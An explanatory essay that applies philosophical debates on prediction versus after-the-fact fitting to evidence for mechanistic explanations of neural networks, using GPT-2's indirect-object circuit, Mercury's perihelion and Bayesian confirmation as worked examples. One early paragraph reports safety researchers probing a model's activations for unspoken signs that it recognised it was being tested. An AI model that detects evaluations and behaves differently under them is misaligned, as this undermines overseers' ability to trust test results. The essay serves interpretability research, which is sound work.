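# Prediction and after-the-fact fitting as evidence for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

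## Circuits, hypotheses and evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. The network learns this computation during training and stores it in millions or billions of numerical weights, so developers do not write it themselves. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behavior, and by what steps. Researchers check such hypotheses against what the network does, which raises an old question in the philosophy of science about whether evidence counts for more when researchers predicted it from a hypothesis than when they built the hypothesis to fit it.

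Suppose two researchers study a language model that completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ..." with "Mary". Both hypothesize that certain parts of the model detect the name that occurs twice and suppress it, so that the model outputs the other name. The first researcher formed this hypothesis by studying ordinary sentences of this kind. She then predicted that the model should make more mistakes if Mary's name also occurred twice, tried such sentences, and found the mistakes. The second researcher noticed the mistakes by accident, looked for a mechanism that would explain them, and arrived at the same hypothesis. Both now have the same data. Does the first researcher have better reason to believe the hypothesis than the second?

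The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a model. Tests cover only a small part of what a model will encounter in use, and a mechanistic explanation is attractive because it might cover the rest. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. An explanation fitted to tests already run might give that ability, or it might hold only for those tests.

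Developers already use evidence from inside their models. In 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long report of safety evaluations, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company's researchers searched the model's internal activations for unspoken signs that it had detected a test, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behavior changed. Such evidence could be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, and readers of that argument need to know how strong the evidence is.

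### Components, circuits and ablation

The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers study it partly because it is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream, and its 12 layers read from that stream and add their results back to it. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, then writes into the current position a function of what it read at the heavily weighted ones. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the stream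 into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

One can draw all this as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a practical definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. A circuit is distinct from an algorithm, which is the procedure the circuit supposedly implements. Two different circuits could implement the same algorithm.

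Researchers find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with an uninformative value and seeing what changes. The crudest value is zero, but later parts of the network may depend on the component's typical output, so a zero can disturb them more than it should. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, which removes what varies between texts and keeps what stays constant. In activation patching, a closely related method, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and an altered one, then reruns it on one of the prompts with a single component's output taken from the other run.

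Ablation also works the other way round. Instead of removing the circuit, one can remove everything else and ask how well the circuit does alone. Faithfulness is the measure of this, how closely a circuit run on its own reproduces the full model's behavior. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the form now common:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

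Here m is a measure of performance, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty baseline. The score can go above 1, since the ablated parts may have been lowering the full model's performance. The score also depends on the ablation method. *CircuitKIT*, a 2026 software toolkit for circuit research, reports results under several ablation methods because changing the method can reverse the ranking of two circuit-finding techniques.

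### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022 the sentence about John and Mary became the subject of what was then, as far as its investigators knew, the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behavior of a language model from end to end. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role, and proposed that GPT-2 small solves it in three steps:

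1. Find all the names that have occurred so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the measure ignores every other word. The right name received an average probability of only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small on the exact next token and reported 79.7 percent accuracy.

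The sentences all came from 15 templates. Each template introduced two people, named one of them again, and ended just before the other's name; only the names, places, objects and the order of the first two names varied. For mean ablation, the team filled the same templates with three unrelated names to keep the grammar but remove the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that alters a component's influence only along chosen routes, to look for heads that directly affect the logits at the final position. A few heads in the last layers stood out. Three of these raised the logit difference and attended mainly to Mary. They conjectured that these three heads copy whatever name they attend to, and checked this against the heads' weights. Given a name as input, each head's output placed that name among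 the top five candidates more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these heads name mover heads.

The next step was to find what directs the name movers to Mary rather than John. Path patching pointed to four earlier heads, which read from the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". These four depend on other heads that become active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, including heads that make the right answer less likely and backups that take over when the name movers are removed.

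### What one study can claim

A study like this can make three separate claims: that these components matter to the behavior, that they implement this algorithm, and that the model will behave accordingly on new inputs. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may show that a component affects a behavior but still be compatible with several accounts of what the component does.

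The claim that the heads matter is the best supported of the three. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all other heads and left the MLP blocks in place, the circuit's average logit difference fell short of the full model's by 0.46, or 13 percent. But a simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. And when they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because the backups compensated. Faithfulness measures what a circuit can support, but as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, one has to remove the circuit to find out how far the intact model depends on it.

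The claim about the algorithm needs more evidence. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the intermediate steps inside the model. Wang and colleagues did examine intermediate steps. They suspected that the four heads directing the name movers pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name, so they patched in outputs from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. With both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". This result is much more specific than a drop in performance, and it supports both the claim that the heads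 have some effect and an account of what they do.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model cares most about its behavior on new inputs, and the 2022 study included one test of this. If the model relies on detecting repetition, a second "Mary" should cause errors. The team added a middle sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the model had to choose. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. The error rate was only 0.4 percent in control passages whose middle sentence contained an extra "John" instead, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors.

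This is a success for the hypothesis, but a less precise one than it may look, because the hypothesis predicted the direction of the effect and not its size. Taken literally, the three-step algorithm drops both names and has nothing left to output, which suggests that each name should come out ahead about half the time. The model still ranked "Mary" higher in about three cases out of four. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they did not fully understand the mechanism behind them. Makou and colleagues note that later work found harmless inputs on which the circuit fails systematically.

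### Confirmation, prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the probability that the hypothesis is true. Confirmation in this sense comes in degrees and falls well short of proof. The standard way to calculate it is Bayes's rule, which is simplest when one works with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

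odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader gives the repetition hypothesis a probability of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, before the doubled-name test. She thinks a sharp rise in errors is 90 percent likely if the hypothesis is true and 30 percent likely if it is false, since an extra name might cause errors for some other reason. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. When the errors appear, her odds become 3 to 4, and her probability rises to about 43 percent. If she had thought the errors 90 percent likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have learned nothing about the hypothesis from the test, however well the hypothesis fitted the result.

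From here on, a prediction is evidence that a hypothesis entails or makes likely and that nobody used to build the hypothesis. An accommodation is evidence that someone built the hypothesis to fit. Older writers distinguished the two by whether the evidence came after the hypothesis, and what makes evidence new is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

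Bayes's rule has no term for when someone thought of a hypothesis. If the two researchers start from the same odds and agree on the likelihood ratio, they must finish with the same odds, and her forecast adds no support. Still, the intuition that a forecast should count for more is strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, advocates of this intuition argue that a theory shaped around a fact was bound to get that fact right, with no risk of failure, so fitting it achieved little. Anyone who wants to keep both the rule and the intuition has to show that the history of a hypothesis changes one of the numbers in the calculation.

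The 2022 study contains evidence of both kinds. Wang and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the logit difference over sentences from their templates, then scored the finished circuit by its logit difference over sentences from the same templates. The score of 87 percent is still evidence that these heads matter, since a small set of heads need not have sufficed. It is weak evidence for the three-step algorithm, because a circuit selected this way would probably score well whatever algorithm it ran. By contrast, the team checked the heads that supposedly detect repetition on data that had not been used to build the hypothesis. On sequences of random tokens, with no names or grammar, these heads still attended strongly to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token. A head that merely tracked grammatical subjects would probably not have behaved this way.

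Readers of a published study often cannot tell which results were predicted and which were explained afterward. Sharkey and colleagues describe circuit research as a loop in which investigators guess at a component's function, test the guess and revise it, and they observe that papers rarely show this process, only the description it produced. A result that looks like a successful prediction may have prompted the final revision. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that a skeptic given only the claim that some head does some job cannot tell whether the researcher found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. That study set numerical pass thresholds before the analysis so that nobody could quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passed.

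## What makes a prediction novel

Defining a prediction as evidence that nobody used to build the hypothesis leaves open what counts as using it. Philosophers adopted this definition after giving up a simpler test based on dates. Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must risk refutation, wanted to test a theory by predictions that we would expect to fail if we didn't have the theory. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, asked for facts that were "hitherto unexpected". Carrier points out in *On Novel Facts* (1988) that such facts must have been improbable given accepted knowledge, as well as unknown. Popper and Lakatos both relied on the idea of temporal novelty. A fact is temporally novel for a theory if nobody knew it was true when the theory's author constructed the theory.

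### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's orbit is the usual test case. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts a little with every revolution. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but astronomers had measured about 45 more, with an uncertainty of 5. On November 18, 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, adds 43 (Janssen and Renn, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, 2021).

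The discrepancy was by then more than fifty years old, so it was not temporally novel. Yet most philosophers in this debate agree that it supported the theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, asks why old evidence should always count for less when the order of discovery may be an accident.

In 1973 Elie Zahar, who worked in Lakatos's framework, proposed a definition of novelty under which Mercury's known behavior would count as novel evidence for Einstein's theory. He called a fact novel if it did not belong to the "problem-situation" that governed the construction of the hypothesis. But his argument about Mercury relied on a different condition, that Einstein had not used the planet's known behavior in constructing the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Gardner with separating the two conditions. Evidence is problem-novel if it was not part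 of the problem the theory's author set out to solve, and use-novel if the author did not build the theory to fit it.

The two definitions apply differently to Mercury. The Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury* records that Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravitation would explain the planet's motion. Because he had this problem in mind from early on, the result is hardly problem-novel. It is use-novel only if he did not use the observed value of that motion to construct the theory.

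In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* (outline) theory. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, gives both formulas for the extra shift per revolution:

*Entwurf* theory: 1.25πA / (a(1 − e²))

General relativity: 3πA / (a(1 − e²))

Here A is proportional to the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. The 1913 formula yields 18 arcseconds per century, five-twelfths of the later value. Einstein could not have tuned a constant in either formula to match the observations, because the multipliers 1.25 and 3 follow from each theory's equations.

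Still, the observed shift in Mercury's orbit had some influence on Einstein. He kept the *Entwurf* theory for two more years even though it gave the wrong value for the shift, but in November 1915 he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that this error was one of his reasons for abandoning it. Weinstein attributes the change chiefly to Einstein's discovery that the theory also failed to handle rotation, which Einstein connected with the error about Mercury.

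So known data can influence a theory by fixing its details or by eliminating its predecessors, and the definition of use-novelty leaves unclear whether elimination counts as use. How much this matters depends on how many candidates the data eliminated. Einstein discarded one theory, and its replacement would have been very unlikely to come within 5 arcseconds of the right value by luck. A researcher who discards 200 candidate circuits before one reproduces a known behavior has used that behavior heavily, even if she never adjusted the last circuit to fit it.

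### The author's route to the theory

Problem-novelty and use-novelty both depend on what a theorist was doing, and many philosophers find this hard to accept. Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that two scientists could reach the same theory by different routes, and the same evidence would then support the theory when one proposed it but not when the other did. Jarrett Leplin objected more generally that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to affect the theory's standing in a way that could give them a central role.

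Carrier also uses Antoine Lavoisier's theory of combustion to illustrate a practical difficulty. One historian holds that Lavoisier started from the bubbling release of gas when metal compounds turn back into metal. The traditional view is that he started from the question of why metals gain weight when heated in air. The release of gas can support his theory only if the traditional view is right. The evidence for oxygen would therefore change with every new opinion about what Lavoisier had in mind in 1772.

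Gardner tried to simplify the question by asking only whether the theorist knew the fact when constructing the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, he treated ignorance of a fact as conclusive evidence that the theorist had not used it. But readers usually have only the theorist's word for what she knew. Mercury's orbit is not novel by this test, since Einstein knew about the discrepancy, and the test seems to reward knowing less. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, raises a similar worry that valuing novelty in general conflicts with the principle that one should use all the evidence one has. *Introduction Novel Predictions*, by Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, summarizes another notion, Eric Barnes's endorsement novelty, which concerns a scientist's grounds for endorsing a theory.

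Worrall's definition depends on whether anyone would have *needed* the evidence to construct the theory, regardless of who in fact used it. If some reasonable route to the theory does not presuppose the evidence, the evidence counts as a prediction. He works this out most fully for data that fix a theory's free parameters. Mercury's orbit has a good claim to count as a prediction of general relativity under this definition. According to Weinstein, Einstein had considered the central expression of his November 1915 equations in 1912, before he and Besso calculated anything about Mercury. He set it aside because he could not see how to recover Newton's theory from it as an approximation.

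Worrall's criterion also changes the verdict on the two researchers who studied the sentence about John and Mary. The errors with a doubled name are use-novel only for the researcher who predicted them, because her colleague started from them. On Worrall's criterion they count as a prediction for both, because ordinary sentences were enough to suggest the hypothesis. This answers Leplin, but the criterion gives a clear verdict only in easy cases. As Carrier says of such criteria, nobody needs a fact that is still unknown, and everybody needs data to set an adjustable constant. Most known facts fall between these cases, and to judge them one has to imagine how someone might have built the theory without them.

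### Rivals and unlikely results

Musgrave himself proposes that evidence is novel for a theory if the theory entails it and the best available rival does not, either because the rival entails something contrary or because it has no consequence on the matter. By this standard, the shift in Mercury's orbit is novel evidence for Einstein's theory, regardless of what Einstein knew or when, because Newton's theory gives the wrong shift.

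Worrall's counterexample is another astronomical effect, the precession of the equinoxes, caused by a slow turning of the Earth's axis. Newton's theory and general relativity explain it equally naturally. Musgrave's account implies that the effect cannot support general relativity, and that it stopped supporting Newton's theory as soon as general relativity appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the effect had changed. Worrall concludes that the effect supports both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

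Likelihood ratios support his view. If two hypotheses make a result equally probable, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the result doesn't favor either one, but it can still support both over a third hypothesis that made it improbable. Musgrave's condition therefore works better as a test of whether evidence can distinguish between two particular hypotheses than as a definition of support. That test is often what someone needs when comparing two accounts of the same circuit.

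Alai (2013), in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument*, combines several of these ideas in a notion he calls functional novelty. It places three conditions on the predicted data:

1. They play no essential part in building the theory or in choosing its auxiliary assumptions, the extra assumptions that connect it to observation.
2. They are improbable beforehand.
3. They differ in kind from the data that did play an essential part.

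Alai holds that novelty comes in degrees and does not depend on whether the theorist knew the data or meant to accommodate them. The Mercury case satisfies the first two conditions well, but whether it satisfies the third is debatable. Einstein did rely on related data, because he required his equations to reproduce Newton's theory as an approximation, and much of the evidence for that theory comes from the orbits of the planets. The bending of starlight by the Sun, which astronomers confirmed in 1919, was less like the data he had used.

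### What interpretability papers call predictions

The results that interpretability researchers call "predictions" vary widely in novelty, and Carrier's way of counting facts helps sort them. In the seventeenth century, Evangelista Torricelli proposed that air has weight and presses on everything beneath it. This implied that a column of liquid would stand lower on a mountain, and an experiment on the Puy de Dôme in France confirmed it. Carrier argues that repeating the experiment on other mountains only helps to establish the same fact, and that a new fact requires a relation between new variables, such as the height of the column and the density of the liquid.

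Held-out prompts of the same format do little to distinguish between competing explanations. Suppose an analyst builds a circuit from 1,000 sentences and tests it on 1,000 others from the same templates. The results on the second set are use-novel because she did not use them to build the circuit. But almost any hypothesis that fits the first set will also fit the second, including the guess that the model will behave as it did before. Such a test is mainly useful for exposing overfitting, where the circuit fits accidents of the first sample.

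**A new intervention on the same prompts** introduces a new variable. When Wang and colleagues reversed the signals about the repeated name, GPT-2 small favored the wrong name. Many hypotheses that fit the model's ordinary outputs would have given no reason to expect this. An intervention adds less evidence if it closely resembles the one that found the circuit, as when an analyst ablates a head she selected because patching it had a large effect.

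A new prompt format is informative if competing hypotheses imply different results for it. The random-token test of the heads that supposedly detect repetition met this condition. If the analyst only rewords the sentences and the model still answers correctly, the result fits every hypothesis on which the model can do the task.

A prediction can be novel because it describes **a behavior never reported**, whatever prompts produce it. The doubled-name test is novel in this way, as well as in its format, if nobody had described those errors before. The model almost never made such errors on the ordinary prompts, so simple extrapolation from its past performance would have missed them.

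A prediction can be about **a new training outcome**, which is what will happen when someone trains a network under stated conditions, such as on a smaller dataset. No one can have fitted a hypothesis to the behavior of a network that does not exist yet. However, the prediction also relies on assumptions about training. A hypothesis about 26 heads in GPT-2 small implies nothing about another network without an added claim about how training produces such heads. If the prediction fails, that claim may be wrong, rather than the hypothesis.

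| Prediction | Temporally novel | Problem-novel | Novel relative to rivals | Functionally novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, same format | Individual results only | No | Rarely | No |
| New intervention, same prompts | If nobody has run it | Partly | If rivals propose different internal steps | If the result is improbable and the intervention unlike earlier ones |
| New prompt format | If nobody has tried it | Usually | If rivals imply a different result | If the result is improbable |
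| Behavior never reported | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| New training outcome | If nobody has trained such a network | Usually | If rivals imply a different outcome | If the outcome is improbable and unlike earlier runs |

The table omits use-novelty and Worrall's criterion because all five kinds of prediction can satisfy both. They are therefore of little use for grading predictions, since they don't distinguish a prediction about another thousand sentences from the same templates from a prediction of a failure no one expected. The rows are not strictly ordered from weak to strong, because a prediction of the exact size of an intervention's effect can be better evidence than a vague prediction that a newly trained network will do worse.

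### Accuracy and fruitfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, bring part of this debate into interpretability. They distinguish the accuracy of an explanation E from its fruitfulness:

Acc(E) = P(x_T | E)

Fruit(E) = P(x_I | E)

Accuracy is the probability, if the explanation is true, of the data x_T that researchers fitted it to. Fruitfulness is the same probability for x_I, later data that they could not access when they made the explanation. Accuracy is like a machine-learning model's score on its training data, and fruitfulness is like its score on a held-out test set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count fruitfulness among the most important virtues for deciding between explanations.

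They add in a footnote that the later data can be of two kinds. The data may come from the same distribution as the old data, in which case researchers could plausibly have observed them before making the explanation. Or the distribution may shift because the explanation leads researchers to look for observations that might refute it, which they would not plausibly have made otherwise. Held-out prompts from the same templates are of the first kind, and the doubled-name sentences are of the second. The formula covers both kinds, so a fruitfulness score means little unless we know where the data came from.

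Neither formula clearly covers Mercury's shift. It does not belong to x_T, because Einstein had not fitted general relativity to it, or to x_I, because he had access to the measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe accuracy as fit with the data available when someone creates the explanation. That wording would put Mercury's shift under accuracy, together with the facts an author deliberately builds a theory to fit.

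Fruitfulness also does not take rival hypotheses into account. Suppose two hypotheses about a circuit each give the model a 95 percent chance of correctly answering any new prompt of the usual format. If the model answers ten such prompts correctly, and the results are independent, both hypotheses have a fruitfulness of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the ten successes give no reason to prefer one over the other.

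### Two hard cases

Suppose an analyst works out from her circuit hypothesis that a model should fail on sentences containing a certain kind of list. She finds the failure, then learns that another group published it a year earlier. Her prediction is not temporally novel, because the field already knew about the failure. It passes Gardner's test because she didn't know about it, and for the same reason it is normally use-novel. It also meets Worrall's criterion and Alai's first condition, which require that someone could reach the hypothesis without using the failure, as she did. Whether it meets Musgrave's condition depends on whether the best competing hypothesis also implies the failure, which may have changed since the publication if other researchers have built explanations for it.

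The earlier publication does not by itself weaken her evidence. If her hypothesis were false, it would be equally unlikely to lead her to a real failure whether or not others already knew of it. But the result may have reached her indirectly. She may have taken her prompts from a dataset whose makers knew about the failure, or followed a colleague's hint about which heads to examine. A dated record of her hypothesis and materials would help, but a date alone cannot rule out earlier fitting. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field* (2013), imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence.

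The problem is worse when a language model proposes the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher gives a model the ablation results for GPT-2 small on ordinary sentences, and it proposes the three-step algorithm and predicts errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues reported those errors in 2022, so the model's training text may well describe them. That report could have shaped the proposal even if the researcher never mentioned it, and asking the model what it relied on would not settle whether it did. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to intend to fit the errors, so definitions of novelty that depend on the theorist's intentions cannot settle whether the prediction is novel.

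Worrall's criterion gives an answer, since the hypothesis can be reached from ordinary sentences. But it does not settle whether the model reached it that way or repeated a published conclusion. If the model repeated it, the hypothesis keeps whatever support the original study gave it, and the model's forecast adds none. Douglas and Magnus suggest a default for human scientists that also suits this case, which is to presume accommodation when it is hard to distinguish from a use-novel prediction. Accommodation still provides some support.

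The researcher can then look for a result that the model cannot have read about. It must be more recent than the training text and absent from anything the model found by searching while it worked. Rerunning the published test with new names would meet these requirements, but it fails Alai's third condition because the outcome would be too similar to data the model may have learned. An intervention that nobody has run is a better choice, and so is a network trained after the model has given its final forecast.

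## Whether the order of hypothesis and evidence matters in itself

In 1885 Johann Balmer used measured wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off to build a short formula for them. The formula also gave wavelengths he had not known about. In *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Colin Howson takes up the philosopher Carl Hempel's question of whether these extra wavelengths would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had had them in his data from the start. The formula and the measurements are the same either way, so any difference in support must come from the order or from something associated with it.

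Strong predictivism holds that prediction is in itself better evidence than after-the-fact fitting, while weak predictivism holds that it is only a sign of some other merit. A judge might already know how simple Balmer's formula is, how many others he tried and how accurate the measurements were. If strong predictivism is true, learning whether the formula or the measurements came first should still change her confidence in the formula.

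### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute grew out of theories about things nobody could see. In the eighteenth century, David Hartley claimed that a subtle fluid in the brain and nerves transmits vibrations. He defended the claim by how much it explained, including sleep, memory and paralysis. His critics answered that Descartes's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy could also explain all the known facts if adjusted enough.

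Defenders of such theories got a better example from a prize competition at the French Academy, which Barnes recounts in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Augustin Fresnel had submitted a wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its center. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

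When a theory gets a result right that would be improbable if the theory were false, it is reasonable to count that success as good evidence for the theory. William Whewell went further and argued that a theory that successfully forecast something surprising had to be true, because luck could not explain its success. That conclusion is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's astronomy among the false theories that philosophers have credited with impressive novel predictions.

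This weaker version does not require the result to be new. In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere imagines that an earlier astronomer, Delisle, had already published an observation of the bright spot, that Fresnel had never heard of it, and that one of the judges remembered it while reading Fresnel's essay. Giere thinks the judges should have been just as convinced, because a wrong theory was about as unlikely to match an observation Fresnel didn't know about as one made later.

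John Stuart Mill went further and denied that successful prediction deserves any special weight. He thought it would impress the uninformed, and found it strange that scientists should value it so highly. John Maynard Keynes agreed in 1921, calling the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, so data that fit the hypothesis add to the support it already had. If the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes thought, it gains no extra support from happening to come before the data.

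Keynes's explanation fits the two researchers who studied the sentence about John and Mary. The one who predicted the errors already had evidence from ordinary sentences. Her colleague started from the errors, and if he had no other evidence, his hypothesis was less well supported. If he then studied the ordinary sentences too, there would be no remaining difference between them in Keynes's view.

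### Data that could not refute the hypothesis

Giere did not think that dates matter in themselves either, but he did think that a theorist's use of the data matters a great deal. Fresnel knew the pattern that light makes at a straight edge and would not consider any model that got it wrong. Any model he put forward was therefore almost certain to give the right pattern, whether or not it was right about diffraction in general. Giere concluded that the straight-edge pattern could not be part of a good test. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

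1. A fit between a hypothesis and the evidence is not a good test if the fit was highly probable even if the hypothesis is false.
2. If someone built the hypothesis to fit the evidence, the fit was certain no matter what.
3. So evidence that someone built a hypothesis to fit cannot be a good test of it.

Philosophers call the resulting position the null support thesis. It is an extreme form of strong predictivism because it gives accommodated evidence no weight.

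Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, answers with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket many times, replacing it each time, and then hypothesizes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion in her sample. Say she draws 1,000 times, gets 620 black tickets, and hypothesizes that between 59 and 65 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. She built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet they support it well, because an interval built this way misses the true proportion only about one time in twenty.

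Mayo traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the phrase "no matter what". It could mean that the fit was certain whatever the data turned out to be, or that it was certain whether the hypothesis was true or false. Only the second would make the evidence worthless. In her example, Mayo averages her students' test scores and hypothesizes that the class average is 1121. Her method would have produced a hypothesis that fitted the scores whatever they were. But barring a slip in arithmetic, she would not have arrived at 1121 if the average were something else.

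Other methods that always produce a passing hypothesis are worthless. Mayo describes a wishful pollster who concludes, whatever the sample shows, that at least half the population approves of the president. She also discusses the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, after the first news reports, and few people believed them. Within a week, investigators had traced an identification number on a piece of the van to the man who rented it. All these hypotheses came after the explosion. Anyone could have made a phone call, but the number would probably not have led to this man if he had not rented the van.

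These examples refute the null support thesis, but they are unusually favorable to accommodation. In the urn example, a background theory already settles everything except one number, and in the classroom example, the data entail the hypothesis. Worrall's later work explains that in other cases, the underlying theory needs independent support. For example, a physicist can use the light and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The bands support the wave theory with that wavelength filled in only if there is already independent reason to accept the wave theory. Likewise, if ablation is a good measure of importance, ablation results can show which head matters most on a set of sentences, but they do not by themselves show that the model follows a three-step algorithm.

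Giere also had a more cautious argument, which these replies don't answer. He allowed that the straight-edge pattern could count as a test if we knew how likely Fresnel was to find a satisfactory model when using that pattern as a constraint. But he said this probability is at best unknown, and may be low, because experienced scientists often propose unsatisfactory models. The corresponding probability is also unknown in most circuit research. Statisticians know how often an interval from 1,000 draws will miss, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an analyst who fits an algorithm to ablation data gets the algorithm wrong.

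### Unequal priors and old evidence

Howson agreed with Keynes that predicted hypotheses often end up more probable, and used Bayes's rule to show why this need not have anything to do with the order. Suppose hypothesis A implies a result without any adjustment. Hypothesis B has an adjustable quantity with ten equally likely settings. One setting implies the result and the other nine rule it out. With invented numbers, the argument goes like this:

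1. Before the result, A and B each have a probability of 0.20.
2. B with its quantity fixed at the successful setting is a more specific claim than B, so it is less probable. Here its probability is 0.02.
3. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other hypotheses, which give the result a probability of 0.05.
4. The total probability of the result is 0.20 + 0.02 + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.25.
5. After the result, A has a probability of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and the fitted version of B has 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08.

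Hypothesis A, which predicted the result, was ten times as probable as the fitted version of B before the result and still is. The result multiplied the probability of each by four, so it supported both in the same proportion. These probabilities would be the same if someone had guessed the successful setting of B in advance.

B's flexibility still counts against it. Before anyone fixed the setting, the result had a probability of only 0.1 under B, and the probability of B as a whole has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08. An analyst comparing the two general accounts of the network should therefore count the result in favor of A, by a likelihood ratio of ten to one. A's advantage comes from how much each account left open, not from prediction itself.

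Some other philosophers who use probability theory or statistics reject this diagnosis. Mayo objects that when a fitted hypothesis deserves less credit, the problem is in how it was tested, and that adjusting the prior probabilities misplaces the problem. Hudson argued in 2006 that Bayes's rule does show that novel predictions are valuable, using a formalism that Howson had published with Allan Franklin. Howson replied the following year. Howson's argument also requires someone to assign the priors, which is easy for an urn or a dial with ten settings but difficult for a hypothesis about 26 attention heads, where even the alternatives are hard to list.

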